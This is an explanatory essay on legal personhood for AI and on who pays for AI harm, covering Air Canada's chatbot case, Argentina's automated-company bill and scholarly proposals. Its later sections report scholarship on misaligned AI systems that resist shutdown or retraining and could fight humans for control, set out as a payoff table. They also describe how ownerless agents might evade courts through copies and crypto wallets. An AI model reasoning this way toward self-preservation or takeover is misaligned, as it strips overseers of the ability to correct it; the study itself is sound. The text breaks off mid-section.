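# Legal personhood for AI systems and who pays when they cause harm

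## What legal personhood is and who answers for AI harm today

Legal personhood is the status that lets something own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Every human being has it from birth. Companies and states have it too, and so do some temples in India and a river in New Zealand. No legal system gives it to an AI system. Legal scholars have argued since the 1980s about whether any should. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" who would be responsible for the damage they did. Under other proposals, the AI system would have no legal status of its own but would make a company's decisions. In some versions, the company would have no human owner.

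Much of the dispute is about who pays. AI systems drive cars, trade and advise customers, and some of the people who deal with them will get hurt or lose money. If the system, or the company it runs, is a legal person, a victim may have a claim only against that person. That may be tolerable if the legal person has money and the prospect of losing it makes accidents rarer. Otherwise the victim bears the loss, rather than the people who built the system and profited from it.

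### A bundle of rights and duties

Lawyers have usually treated personhood as a yes-or-no matter. On the view that Kurki (2023) calls orthodox in *Legal Personhood*, anything that holds or can hold legal rights or duties is a person, and everything else is a thing. This view is hard to reconcile with history. Slaves in the United States before the Civil War counted as property for most purposes, yet courts held them responsible for crimes, and they could appeal their convictions.

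Kurki, a legal theorist at the University of Helsinki, proposes treating legal personhood as a bundle of separable "incidents". They include owning property, having standing in court, being immune from ownership by others, making contracts without a representative, and bearing responsibility for wrongs. Under this proposal, anything that holds most of these incidents is a legal person, though the boundary is fuzzy. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that proposes law reform in England and Wales, also describes legal personality as a bundle whose contents vary between kinds of person.

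A legal person can have some rights and duties without having others. An infant can own a house and sue through a representative, but she cannot sign a contract and is not liable for what she breaks. A company can sign contracts and sue through its managers, but it cannot be a spouse or child, as Novelli, Floridi and Sartor point out in *AI as Legal Persons*. So a legislature that wanted to give an AI system a legal status would have to choose which rights and duties to include, and some choices are plainly bad. For example, an AI system that had a duty to pay damages but could not own anything would have no money to pay them.

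Human beings are natural persons, who have legal personhood because they are human. Companies are juristic (or artificial) persons, which legislatures create because they are useful. AI could in principle be granted personhood on either basis, and the arguments differ. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose both and hold that human-like rights would require a consciousness of the right kind. A company doesn't need to be conscious to be a legal person. Proposals about liability mostly take the company as their model, so their merit depends on what the new status would do for everyone else. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) concludes that most states could give AI some form of legal personality today, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now.

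### Separate assets and limited liability

Much of the commercial value of a company's personhood lies in asset partitioning, the legal separation of the company's assets from its owners' assets. An example takes two lines:

- Ana puts £10,000 into a delivery company, and its robot does £100,000 of harm: the victim can take the company's £10,000 but not Ana's house.
- Ana then runs up private debts: her lenders can take her shares in the company but not the company's robot.

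Limited liability, the rule that owners lose at most what they put in, does not follow automatically from legal personhood. A Scottish partnership, for example, is a legal person, but its partners are still liable for its debts. The Law Commission notes that writers have called limited liability a "privilege". English companies get it on conditions: they must register with the state, name their directors and the people with significant control over them, and file annual accounts. The Commission expects that AI persons with owners would need something similar.

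Some economic work starts from this point and leaves aside questions about minds. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personhood as a grant of asset partitioning and limited liability, and asks who bears the cost when the entity does harm (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). An AI system with no owners would have no shareholders to protect, but if its new status moved claims away from the firm that developed or deployed it, that firm would have much the same protection as Ana.

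### What liability is for

Liability aims to compensate victims and to deter harm. It deters because a company that faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £1 million bill has reason to spend up to £1,000 on a precaution that removes the risk. Economists call such precautions care, meaning anything a party spends money or effort on to make harm less likely or less severe. A policy can achieve one aim without the other. A public fund could compensate every victim in full without giving anyone a reason to be careful. A fine that goes to the treasury may make a company very careful while leaving the victim with nothing.

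Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. An employer's liability for its employees, called vicarious liability, combines elements of both. If a driver negligently hits a cyclist while working, the employer must pay even if it did nothing wrong, so the rule is strict for the employer. But the driver must have committed a wrong and must be someone the law can hold liable. This last requirement matters a good deal when software replaces the driver.

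### The forms a proposal can take

"Legal personhood for AI" can mean quite different things, and objections to one version often miss the others.

The most literal version is AI personhood, where the AI system is itself the legal person. The European Parliament's electronic persons were of this kind. More recently, the economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh described two ways to make AI agents accountable. One is to tie each agent to a responsible human. The other is a variant of AI personhood, in which the agent is given personhood and assets that can be used to pay court judgments.

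An AI-run company with human owners needs no new kind of legal person, because the company is already one and the AI only makes its decisions. China is encouraging something close to this with "one-person companies", in which a single founder works with AI instead of hiring staff. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026), Junhai Liu of Renmin University notes that Chinese policy documents use the label inconsistently. Some apply it to sole proprietorships as well, while others restrict it to limited liability companies with a single human shareholder. The difference matters greatly to anyone such a business injures, because they can ordinarily collect from a sole proprietor's personal savings but not from a shareholder's.

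A memberless company has no owners. Only its founding agreement governs it, and the agreement may hand decisions to software. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argues that existing company statutes permit this, because a person can form the company, write an agreement that gives legal effect to an algorithm's outputs, and then resign. Another American scholar, Lynn LoPucki, accepts that entity law could work this way but considers it dangerous, because regulators could not effectively reach the algorithm behind the entity. The closest existing examples are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that run wholly or partly on rules in blockchain software. Wyoming has let them form as limited liability companies since 2021, and the Marshall Islands has had its own statute for them since 2022. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) stress in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the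 law recognises the organisation, not any autonomous system inside it, and that DAOs still need human input and registration.

Finally, a narrow status would give an AI system only a few items from the bundle. In the 1980s Marshal Willick, writing on American constitutional law, suggested "partial personality", under which a court might recognise an AI as a person for particular purposes only. A statute today might, for example, let a system hold a fund and defend claims against it, but not own anything else or claim any right against the state.

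### Who answers today

Legal personhood for AI is so far only a proposal. Blycha and colleagues, who propose registering every AI agent to a responsible person, state that no AI system has legal personhood. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen, but Novelli and colleagues describe this as largely symbolic, with no concrete consequences for the enforcement of rights.

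Courts are unlikely to grant AI systems personhood without a statute, and no legislature has passed one. Novelli and colleagues cite an analysis of American case law on artificial entities in which judges most often cited a statute as the basis for personhood (45 per cent), followed by the capacity to sue and be sued (15 per cent). The second basis is circular, because personhood itself confers that capacity.

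Claimants therefore pursue the developers, deployers and users of AI systems. The fullest recent account of how this works in one country is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026. The Taskforce is industry-led, and its statements do not bind courts, but Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited its earlier ones. According to *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the statement concludes that ordinary contract law and the law of negligence will deal with most cases.

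According to the statement, AI's lack of personhood does remove one route to liability. Vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool. A company that replaces a clerk with a chatbot is not automatically liable for the chatbot's mistakes, as it would have been for the clerk's. Non-delegable duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, partly fill this gap. The Taskforce thinks that whoever owes such a duty will probably be liable when an AI system does the harm, even if they took care in deciding to use it.

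In share-offering documents from November 2026, quoted by Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic warns investors that it may face claims over its agents' autonomous actions, even where a customer configured, deployed or supervised the agent.

The best-known case involves a small sum. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the reduced fare within a week of booking, and did not get it, although an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

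In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

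People cite the Air Canada case as the moment a court refused to treat an AI system as a person. That is broadly fair, but Air Canada never developed the argument, the sum was tiny, and it is foreseeable that a chatbot might misstate a refund policy. Rivers did not need to ask how the chatbot worked or why it erred. The Taskforce's approach in 2026 is similar. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarises it as focusing less on the false output itself than on careless decisions in design, testing and deployment that allowed it.

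### Two kinds of accountability gap

In harder cases, nobody who can pay or be deterred answers for the harm. Writers call this an accountability gap, but they use the phrase for two situations that have little in common.

Sometimes nobody is legally responsible for harm because the system did something that no one predicted. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that passed every test and met every standard but injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. The manufacturer could argue that the accident was unforeseeable. The Law Commission sees a difficulty with that argument, since a court asks only whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable, and a machine that moves around a house could obviously hurt a baby. The manufacturer may still avoid liability because it took all reasonable precautions and so was not negligent, in which case the family recovers nothing.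 People injured by humans who took reasonable care already face the same result, so the Law Commission leaves open whether any such gap needs filling.

Supporters of AI personhood say it would solve this first situation because the robot itself would become the defendant. But the family would also need grounds for holding the robot liable. If the robot is liable only for negligence, a court has to decide what reasonable care means for a robot, and the Law Commission doubts that a competent human is the right comparison for a system that may be better at some parts of a job and worse at others. If the robot is strictly liable, the family wins. However, the family would also win against a strictly liable manufacturer, without the law creating a new legal person, and the rules on defective products already go some way in that direction.

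In the other situation, someone is clearly responsible but cannot pay. Economists call a defendant judgment-proof when the award exceeds its assets and insurance. Such a defendant also has less reason to take care, because it can lose only what it has. Critics of AI personhood say that it would create defendants like this. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, Chesterman writes, the manufacturer could tell the victim to collect from the car, "an empty formality if that 'person' owns nothing". The Law Commission lists the same worry, that AI systems could serve as "liability shields" for their developers, along with the practical difficulty of letting a machine hold funds at all.

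How far personhood would open this second gap depends on what happens to existing claims. A statute could add the AI system as a defendant and leave everyone else as liable as before. It might even increase their liability. If vicarious liability fails today only because an AI tool is not a person, making it one could let courts treat it like an employee and hold the deployer liable for its wrongs. Or the statute could make the AI system liable instead of the deployer. If British Columbia's law had done that in 2022, Moffatt would have had a valid claim for $812.02 against a chatbot that had no money to pay it.

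## The case for limited liability for companies run by AI

The most prominent government proposal for AI-run companies comes from Argentina. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. The bill would allow companies that operate through software and have no employees. Six days later Milei and Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, pitched the idea to the world's technology firms in the *Financial Times*. They described a "non-human corporation" operated by robots or AI agents (systems that act without constant human supervision). They also promised to keep AI itself free of regulation, as the Buenos Aires Times reported in *Milei promises tech firms new laws and 'unregulated' AI in Argentina* (2026).

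### The argument from investment

Milei argues that AI agents are unpredictable because they use their own judgment in situations that nobody planned for, so limited liability is "not a luxury for such entities; it is a precondition for their existence" (quoted in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams*). An owner who leaves decisions to such a system cannot know in advance what it will do. If she could lose her house because of its mistakes, she would have good reason not to invest.

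Investors usually manage the risk of ventures by spreading their money over many of them, which works only if they can lose no more than they put into each one. Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into each of fifty AI-run companies, and each company has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of causing an accident big enough to bankrupt all its owners. If owners are fully liable, she has about a 5 per cent chance of losing everything each year, and every further company she invests in raises that chance. With limited liability, the same accident costs her the $100,000 she put into that company.

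Victims can lose more than the company's assets, however. Say one of these companies has $1 million in assets, earns $200,000 a year, and would do $50 million of damage in an accident. If the chance of an accident is one in a thousand each year, the expected damage is $50,000 a year, so the company does more good than harm, even though its victims would go mostly unpaid. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected damage is $500,000 a year, far more than the company earns. Its owners expect to bear only $10,000 of that, so they keep operating. Limited liability attracts money to the company in both cases. Milei may well be right that it would produce more AI-run companies, but they would not necessarily be worth having.

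Milei's evidence is historical. He and Sturzenegger say the Dutch East India Company introduced limited liability to the world in 1602, which "unleashed capitalism's full potential" and led to the Industrial Revolution. Milei later compared his reform to the shelter that professors at Glasgow gave James Watt while he worked on the steam engine. But Watt and Matthew Boulton sold their engines through an ordinary partnership, whose partners were liable for all its debts. Britain did not let companies get limited liability just by registering until 1855, when it had been industrialising for most of a century. Parliament usually granted it to canal and railway companies before then, because they needed large sums from many people who would never help to run them. The history therefore supports Milei's case for ventures of that kind, but less clearly for a company that needs no staff and perhaps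 little capital.

### Harari's objections and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered in the *Financial Times* on 8 June, warning that legal status would give AI agents an all-purpose key to financial, economic and political systems, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. He also took up the comparison with the Dutch East India Company, which burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire from Batavia, the city it built there. He wrote that Buenos Aires risked becoming a "new Batavia", according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026).

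Milei set out the core of the government's defence in his reply of 18 June, which his office published as *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026). He argues that a legal person has a net worth, and people with claims know where to direct them. If AI-run companies are riskier than human-run ones, he says, the case for legal personality "becomes stronger, not weaker", because it matters more to know which assets back the activity. If an AI cheated him, he would rather have a claim on some net worth than "no protection at all".

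In most cases of AI harm today, the victim already has someone to sue, so legal personality should not be compared with having no protection at all. Jake Moffatt, for example, had a claim against an airline. Legal personality would help the victim of an AI agent whose operator nobody can find. But it could hurt a victim who would otherwise have sued a rich deployer and now has to sue a poor company that the deployer set up to take on the liability.

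Harari worried that AI would be good at finding loopholes and that nobody could send it to prison. Milei replies that humans find loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 amid accounting fraud. He adds that AI-run companies would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers break the law. But several Enron executives went to prison, and Harari's concern was that AI cannot be sent there.

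Milei identifies a real tension in Harari's claims that an AI system cannot be punished and that it would do everything in its power to avoid bankruptcy, its equivalent of death. Milei infers that an AI system would have more at stake than a human executive and would prefer to stay "strictly within the law". This doesn't follow, because a company that will do anything to avoid bankruptcy has a reason to break the law whenever that would keep it solvent. Milei says only that he finds it likely that AI-run firms will be more risk-averse than human-run ones.

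Milei's best answer to Harari is that the Dutch state gave the East India Company the power to raise armies, govern territory and sign treaties, and an Argentine company would have none of these powers. He also expects AI to make it easier to start a business, so that there will be many small firms rather than a few dominant ones. That would ease Harari's worry about concentrated power, but it wouldn't help people with large claims, because small firms have less money to pay them.

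### What the bill contains

The bill calls its version of the non-human corporation an "automated company". Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by an Argentine law firm, describes companies that do business through algorithms or AI agents "without requiring employees or human resources". They must include the word "Automated" in their names. On this description, ordinary companies can choose to automate and operate without staff. The bill also creates a separate type of company for DAOs, whose members hold their stakes as tokens on a blockchain.

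In both forms, the legal person is the company, not the AI system that runs it. Public debate has often missed this distinction. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* has Milei defending "legal personhood to AI agents", but the official English version of the same sentence refers to "an AI company".

The bill also departs from Milei's pitch on ownership. Milei wrote in the *Financial Times*, as quoted by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". The Next Web took the bill to mean that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders at all. The bill's articles on DAOs suggest otherwise, because they require the founding document to explain how the software will ensure that only members with verified identities can acquire tokens. The company can be dissolved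 if a later change to the software removes those identity checks.

Milei's sentence could still be accurate if it is read as referring only to direct shareholders. The bill would let a single member own a company of any type, and would let one single-member company own a share in another. A company could then have no human among its direct shareholders, although a human would presumably own the company at the top of the chain. Milei also said that companies would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. It is unclear whom a company with no human owners at any level would name.

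Article 260 requires human administrators even for a DAO, the form of company that sounds most autonomous, and the company must record their appointment and removal in the public register. A DAO also needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature and, where money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer. The original rules for automated companies seem to have been looser. They would have let a company use AI to make administrative decisions, although according to one legal analysis cited by The Next Web, a director who configured or supervised the system would still have been responsible for what it did.

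A DAO must keep records that the public can verify and that let someone reconstruct its finances at any later date. Authorities can ask how its technology works, but they need a court order to see any part of the software that counts as a trade secret or intellectual property. That requirement could matter a great deal after an accident, when the software may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

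The company pays a DAO's debts, including those for any harm its software causes, from its own assets. Administrators pay personally if they abuse their powers, act with intent to harm, or break the law or the company's rules or instructions. Carelessness is not a separate ground for personal liability, though a careless administrator may also be breaking a legal duty.

The promoter, who signs the founding document, is also liable, and The Next Web describes this liability as unlimited. But once the company has properly registered, third parties can no longer pursue the promoter for what was owed from the founding stage. This makes the liability a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because most accidents will happen after registration, when the company is trading.

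Marval's short summary mentions neither a minimum capital requirement nor compulsory insurance for automated companies or DAOs. If the final law has neither, a founder could put very little capital into such a company and let it take large risks with other people's property.

### The Senate hearings and the August change

Sturzenegger defended the bill before the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 24 June, saying there was "no reason to think" that companies run by AI would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Paula Taddei Farfán, a government legal official, said that under the reform the state would stop presuming that it knows better than private individuals how to organise their businesses. The session ended without the committee report that would send the bill to the full Senate (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió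 la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled until 11 August, when the ruling party revived it, according to a headline by Ybarra in *Senado* (2026).

Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law and one of twelve speakers that day, agreed that the 1972 law needs replacing but thought this bill would turn companies into a "trap". He said it would only limit the businessman's liability "so that he answers for nothing". Supporters mostly talked about other things, and the Senado de la Nación's account of the hearing, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*, includes no direct answer to Nissen. Matías Álvarez, head of the anti-money-laundering agency, said the bill would keep and strengthen the existing controls. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, said founders were leaving the country because the laws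 of Delaware and Silicon Valley were closer to commercial life.

Critics outside the Senate used similar language. One AI specialist quoted by PYMNTS called the plan "programmed impunity: human gains, social harm and responsibility shifted onto machines". The specialist objected to combining non-human corporations with a complete absence of AI regulation, which seems to be the strongest version of the criticism. A government that gives up regulation depends more on liability to prevent harm, and Milei proposes to limit liability as well.

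The government then made a concession. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party's senators, told the committee in August that the bill would require every automated company to have a responsible person, either a human or a legal person. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (20 August 2026), this means a company with no human involvement is no longer possible.

Bullrich spoke of "physical" people taking responsibility, but she also said it would be enough for the managing body to include one legal person competent to control the automated systems. That legal person could be another limited company with few assets. It is also unclear whether "responsible" means liable for the company's debts. If it means only a duty to supervise the software, a victim could blame the supervisor but might be unable to collect from anyone except the company. The final wording will have to settle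 both points.

The bill was still in committee on 20 August 2026 and had not become law by 27 September. That day, experts interviewed in the news agency EFE's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void that would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity". The Senado de Corrientes, a provincial legislature, has objections unrelated to AI, and has asked the province's national senators to seek changes to articles that it thinks may intrude on the provinces' powers. A separate proposal in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title includes "human responsibility".

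### What the new form would add

Investors in Argentina can already get limited liability. Mondaq's *The irruption of a new business form* explains that a single person or company can set up a simplified corporation and risk only the price of the shares. That corporation can use any number of AI agents. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer quoted in the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'* (2026), says that agents already enter into contracts and move funds on their own, for example in trading, but always inside a company with human owners. Those owners already have the protection that Milei calls a precondition, and anyone who buys shares in an AI developer such as Anthropic will have it too.

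The bill would fill a gap for DAOs. If people pool money through blockchain software without registering a company, a court may treat them as partners, each liable for everything the group owes. Milei cites an American case, *Sarcuni v. bZx*, in which a court accepted that this could happen. A simple way to register, like Wyoming's, would remove the danger whether or not any AI was involved.

A company with no people behind it would be a much bigger change. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* notes that current Argentine law has no concept of a company without members, who must be either humans or legal persons represented by humans. The argument that limited liability encourages investment does not support a company with no owners, because it has no shareholders to reassure. Its lenders do not need reassuring either, because they can never lose more than they lent.

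A company with human owners but no human managers falls between these two cases. Owners might want such a company because managers cost money and some good candidates will refuse a job in which they could be sued for a machine's mistakes. The option to do without human managers is probably the most useful thing a new legal form could offer investors. Bullrich's amendment might take that option away, and the DAO articles never offered it. Victims, however, would lose a person who might have been careful, and who might have had to pay them if she wasn't.

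Putting the word "Automated" in a company's name is also new, and it is sensible because a supplier who sees it can ask for payment in advance or a guarantee from the owner. But a cyclist hit by the company's delivery robot has no chance to ask for either.

Milei and Sturzenegger would have a better case if they could name businesses that failed to raise money because an ordinary limited company did not suit them. The departing founders Heredia Querro describes are some evidence that Argentine company law is out of date, but the start-ups that go to Delaware are mostly ordinary corporations with human shareholders and directors.

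## The case for letting AI systems own assets and answer for harm themselves

Under Argentina's bill, the legal person is a company, regardless of what software runs it. Some scholars would instead make the AI system itself the legal person, with its own property and its own liability for harm. They offer two independent arguments. The first is that victims would have somebody to sue. The second is that an AI system with assets would have something to lose, and so a reason to behave.

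### From an AI trustee to electronic persons

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who holds property and manages it for another person's benefit. Solum imagined AI taking over the job in stages. At first, a program advises a human trustee on investments. Later, the human almost always follows its advice. Finally, someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, perhaps to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes steal.

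A trustee who mismanages the trust has to repay the loss, and a program with no money can't do that. Solum replied that the AI could buy insurance. Kurki repeats this suggestion in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) when discussing AI systems that break the law by mistake.

If the program carelessly loses £200,000 of the trust's money, insurance would compensate the victims. But the program loses nothing, so any pressure to take care has to come from the premium. Insurers would charge more for programs with bad records, and people setting up trusts would choose programs that cost less to insure. That pressure acts on humans, and it would work just as well if a human trustee used the program and bought the policy.

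The idea reached a legislature 25 years later. In its resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament argued that when a robot makes its own decisions, the traditional rules would not identify who should pay. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to "explore, analyse and consider" a list of possible solutions. The last was to create, in the long run, a legal status under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

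The other items on the list, which would have supplied the money, included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into the fund. A public register would give each robot a number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up who had contributed and how much the fund would pay for damage to property. None of this requires the robot to be a legal person. The law can let victims claim directly on a robot's registered fund.

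The European Parliament was also more cautious than its phrase suggests, saying in the same resolution that, at least for now, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It opposed reducing compensation for personal injury merely because a machine had caused the injury.

The Commission never proposed electronic persons. Its May 2017 response covered product liability and safety, insurance and certification for autonomous cars, and research funding, according to the National Law Review. In 2018, 162 experts attacked Parliament's resolution in an open letter. Mady Delvaux, the member who had drafted the resolution, answered that Parliament had only asked the Commission to analyse the question, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. An expert group appointed by the Commission then concluded that legal personality for robots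 was unnecessary, according to Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability*, from January 2020.

### Agents that nobody owns

Those experts could call personhood unnecessary because some person or company can usually be held responsible for a robot. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, starts from a case where nobody can. It describes an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later the agent harms someone, and the victim can find nobody to sue. The same thing could happen if the owner is alive but hides behind anonymous shell companies or a decentralised network.

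Such an agent can also serve legitimate purposes. People might come to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute, and keep trusting it after its owner dies. It could work well for years, until the agent or the world around it changes and its rulings start to cause harm.

Leibo and colleagues would have the law treat the agent itself as the defendant in these cases. Their model is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage far from home, and its owner may be a shell company in a country that ignores foreign judgments. So courts let claimants proceed against the ship. Suppose a freighter wrecks a pier:

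1. **Arrest.** The port company files a claim against the ship, and a court officer arrests it, usually by serving a warrant on board. The ship may not leave. The port company doesn't have to find the owner first.
2. **Security.** An idle ship loses money every day, so the owner usually wants it back quickly. The court releases it once the owner or the owner's insurer guarantees payment of the claim, normally up to the value of the ship. The ship sails, and the port company now has a guarantee to collect on if it wins.
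3. **Sale.** If nobody comes forward, the court decides the claim and sells the ship. The buyer takes it free of old debts, and the court divides the price among the claimants in a fixed order of priority. If the price is too low to pay everyone, those at the back of the queue go short unless they can find the owner.

In practice, arresting a ship works mainly by pressing the owner to post security to get it back, and most owners have insurers who can provide a guarantee within days. In a 1997 case about a cargo on the *Indian Grace*, the House of Lords accordingly treated a claim against a ship as really a claim against its owners. American courts have stayed closer to the idea that the ship itself is the wrongdoer. An AI agent without an owner has nobody to post security for it, so its victims would depend on what it holds and what a court could sell.

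The comparison partly holds, because an AI agent has to get its computing power, bank account and often its underlying model from somebody, just as a ship has to come into port. A court can order those suppliers to freeze the agent's money or cut off its service. Such orders are less effective against an agent that runs on hardware in an uncooperative country or keeps its savings in a cryptocurrency wallet that only it has the key to.

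But a ship can only be in one place, whereas if a court arrests one copy of an agent, other copies can keep working. Leibo and colleagues compare this danger to a "phoenix company", where the people behind a failed company start again under a new name and leave the debts behind.

The sale is a bigger problem. A second-hand freighter may be worth millions to a buyer who had nothing to do with the accident, but a copy of an agent's software may be worth almost nothing, because many agents run on models that anyone can download. A court could usefully take only the money in the agent's accounts and perhaps its customer list.

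Leibo and colleagues propose to solve both problems with registration. An agent would need a certificate to do business, and a court would seize its registered title, meaning its right to operate. Companies that provide models would check the register and refuse to serve agents under sanction. A copy without its own title would be of little use. Registrars could also demand a deposit that an agent would forfeit for breaking the rules, and could treat new agents created by a sanctioned one with suspicion.

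This would probably stop a harmful agent better than it would compensate the victim. A title raises money only if a court can sell it, and one safeguard that Leibo and colleagues discuss would prevent a sale by making agents' identities non-transferable, so that an agent can't shed a bad reputation. The victim's money would then have to come from the deposit, the agent's earnings or an insurer.

### Why not require a sponsor?

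A law requiring every agent to have a sponsor, meaning a human or company that answers for it, would be attractive but insufficient, according to Leibo and colleagues. Sponsors can die, disappear or hide. Even a sponsor who is easy to find may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did.

Strict liability for sponsors would deal with the last point. Death is also less of a difficulty than it looks, because a dead person's property normally passes to heirs or the state. The heirs may not know they have inherited an AI agent, but that is a record-keeping problem.

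Hidden owners are harder to deal with, but registration doesn't solve that problem either, because someone who conceals their control of an agent to avoid being sued is unlikely to register it. If model providers and banks can shut out agents without a certificate, they can also shut out agents without a sponsor. An agent that loses its sponsor could get a temporary caretaker, much as a court appoints an administrator for a failing company.

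That leaves agents that are already running outside any register. Leibo and colleagues expect cases with no identifiable sponsor to become common. If that forecast is right, courts will need a way to freeze what these agents hold and pay it to the people they have harmed. A legal status limited to holding a fund and defending claims against it would be enough.

### Giving an AI system something to lose

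The second argument requires a fuller form of personhood. A locked fund may compensate victims, but an AI system that can never spend the fund has no particular reason to avoid losing it. A fine can deter an AI system only if the system can use its money for its own ends.

Penalties can deter an AI system even if it has no feelings. Kurki imagines an AI that trades shares and decides whether to commit insider trading by weighing the likely profit against the chance of getting caught and the size of the fine. It goes ahead if the result is positive, so a larger fine can deter it. The threat of disabling the AI can work in the same way, because a disabled system can't achieve its goals.

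*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, presents the most developed version of this argument. They mainly worry that humans and advanced AI systems might fight for control of the world, and they think letting AI systems own property and make contracts could prevent it. Their conclusion also has consequences for compensation for road accidents, although that is not their subject.

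Salib and Goldstein have in mind AI systems with three features. The systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people don't want them to have. They can reason strategically, which includes predicting how humans will respond to them. And they are moderately powerful, which Salib and Goldstein define as roughly human-level, with a wide margin on both sides. Such a system would have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk if it tried. Humans can reliably control a low-power system. Salib and Goldstein class today's systems as low-power, although their example, GPT-4, dates from 2023. A high-power system could reliably defeat humanity if it chose to.

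### Why both sides attack

AI systems are now the property of the companies that build them. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of the company's goals would do better to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the law lets it do so. The AI can predict this, and it can't achieve its own goals if somebody deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company.

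Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and an AI. Each can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each side's payoffs are written as numbers, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
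|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking either way, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

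The numbers are based on a few assumptions: a winner takes resources that the loser would have used, fighting destroys some of what both sides want, striking first is better than being struck, and a war in which both sides attack does the most damage.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might seem more promising. In one version of the model, this right moves 1,500 in payoff from humans to the AI when humans exploit it and it obeys. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

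But this peace is fragile. If the prize for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer can keep the peace. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to stop the AI from fighting, which would leave them with 2,999 at most, less than they could get by ignoring the AI. Humans also give something up every day to honour the right, so the AI has good reason to doubt that they will keep doing so.

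### How trade changes the payoffs

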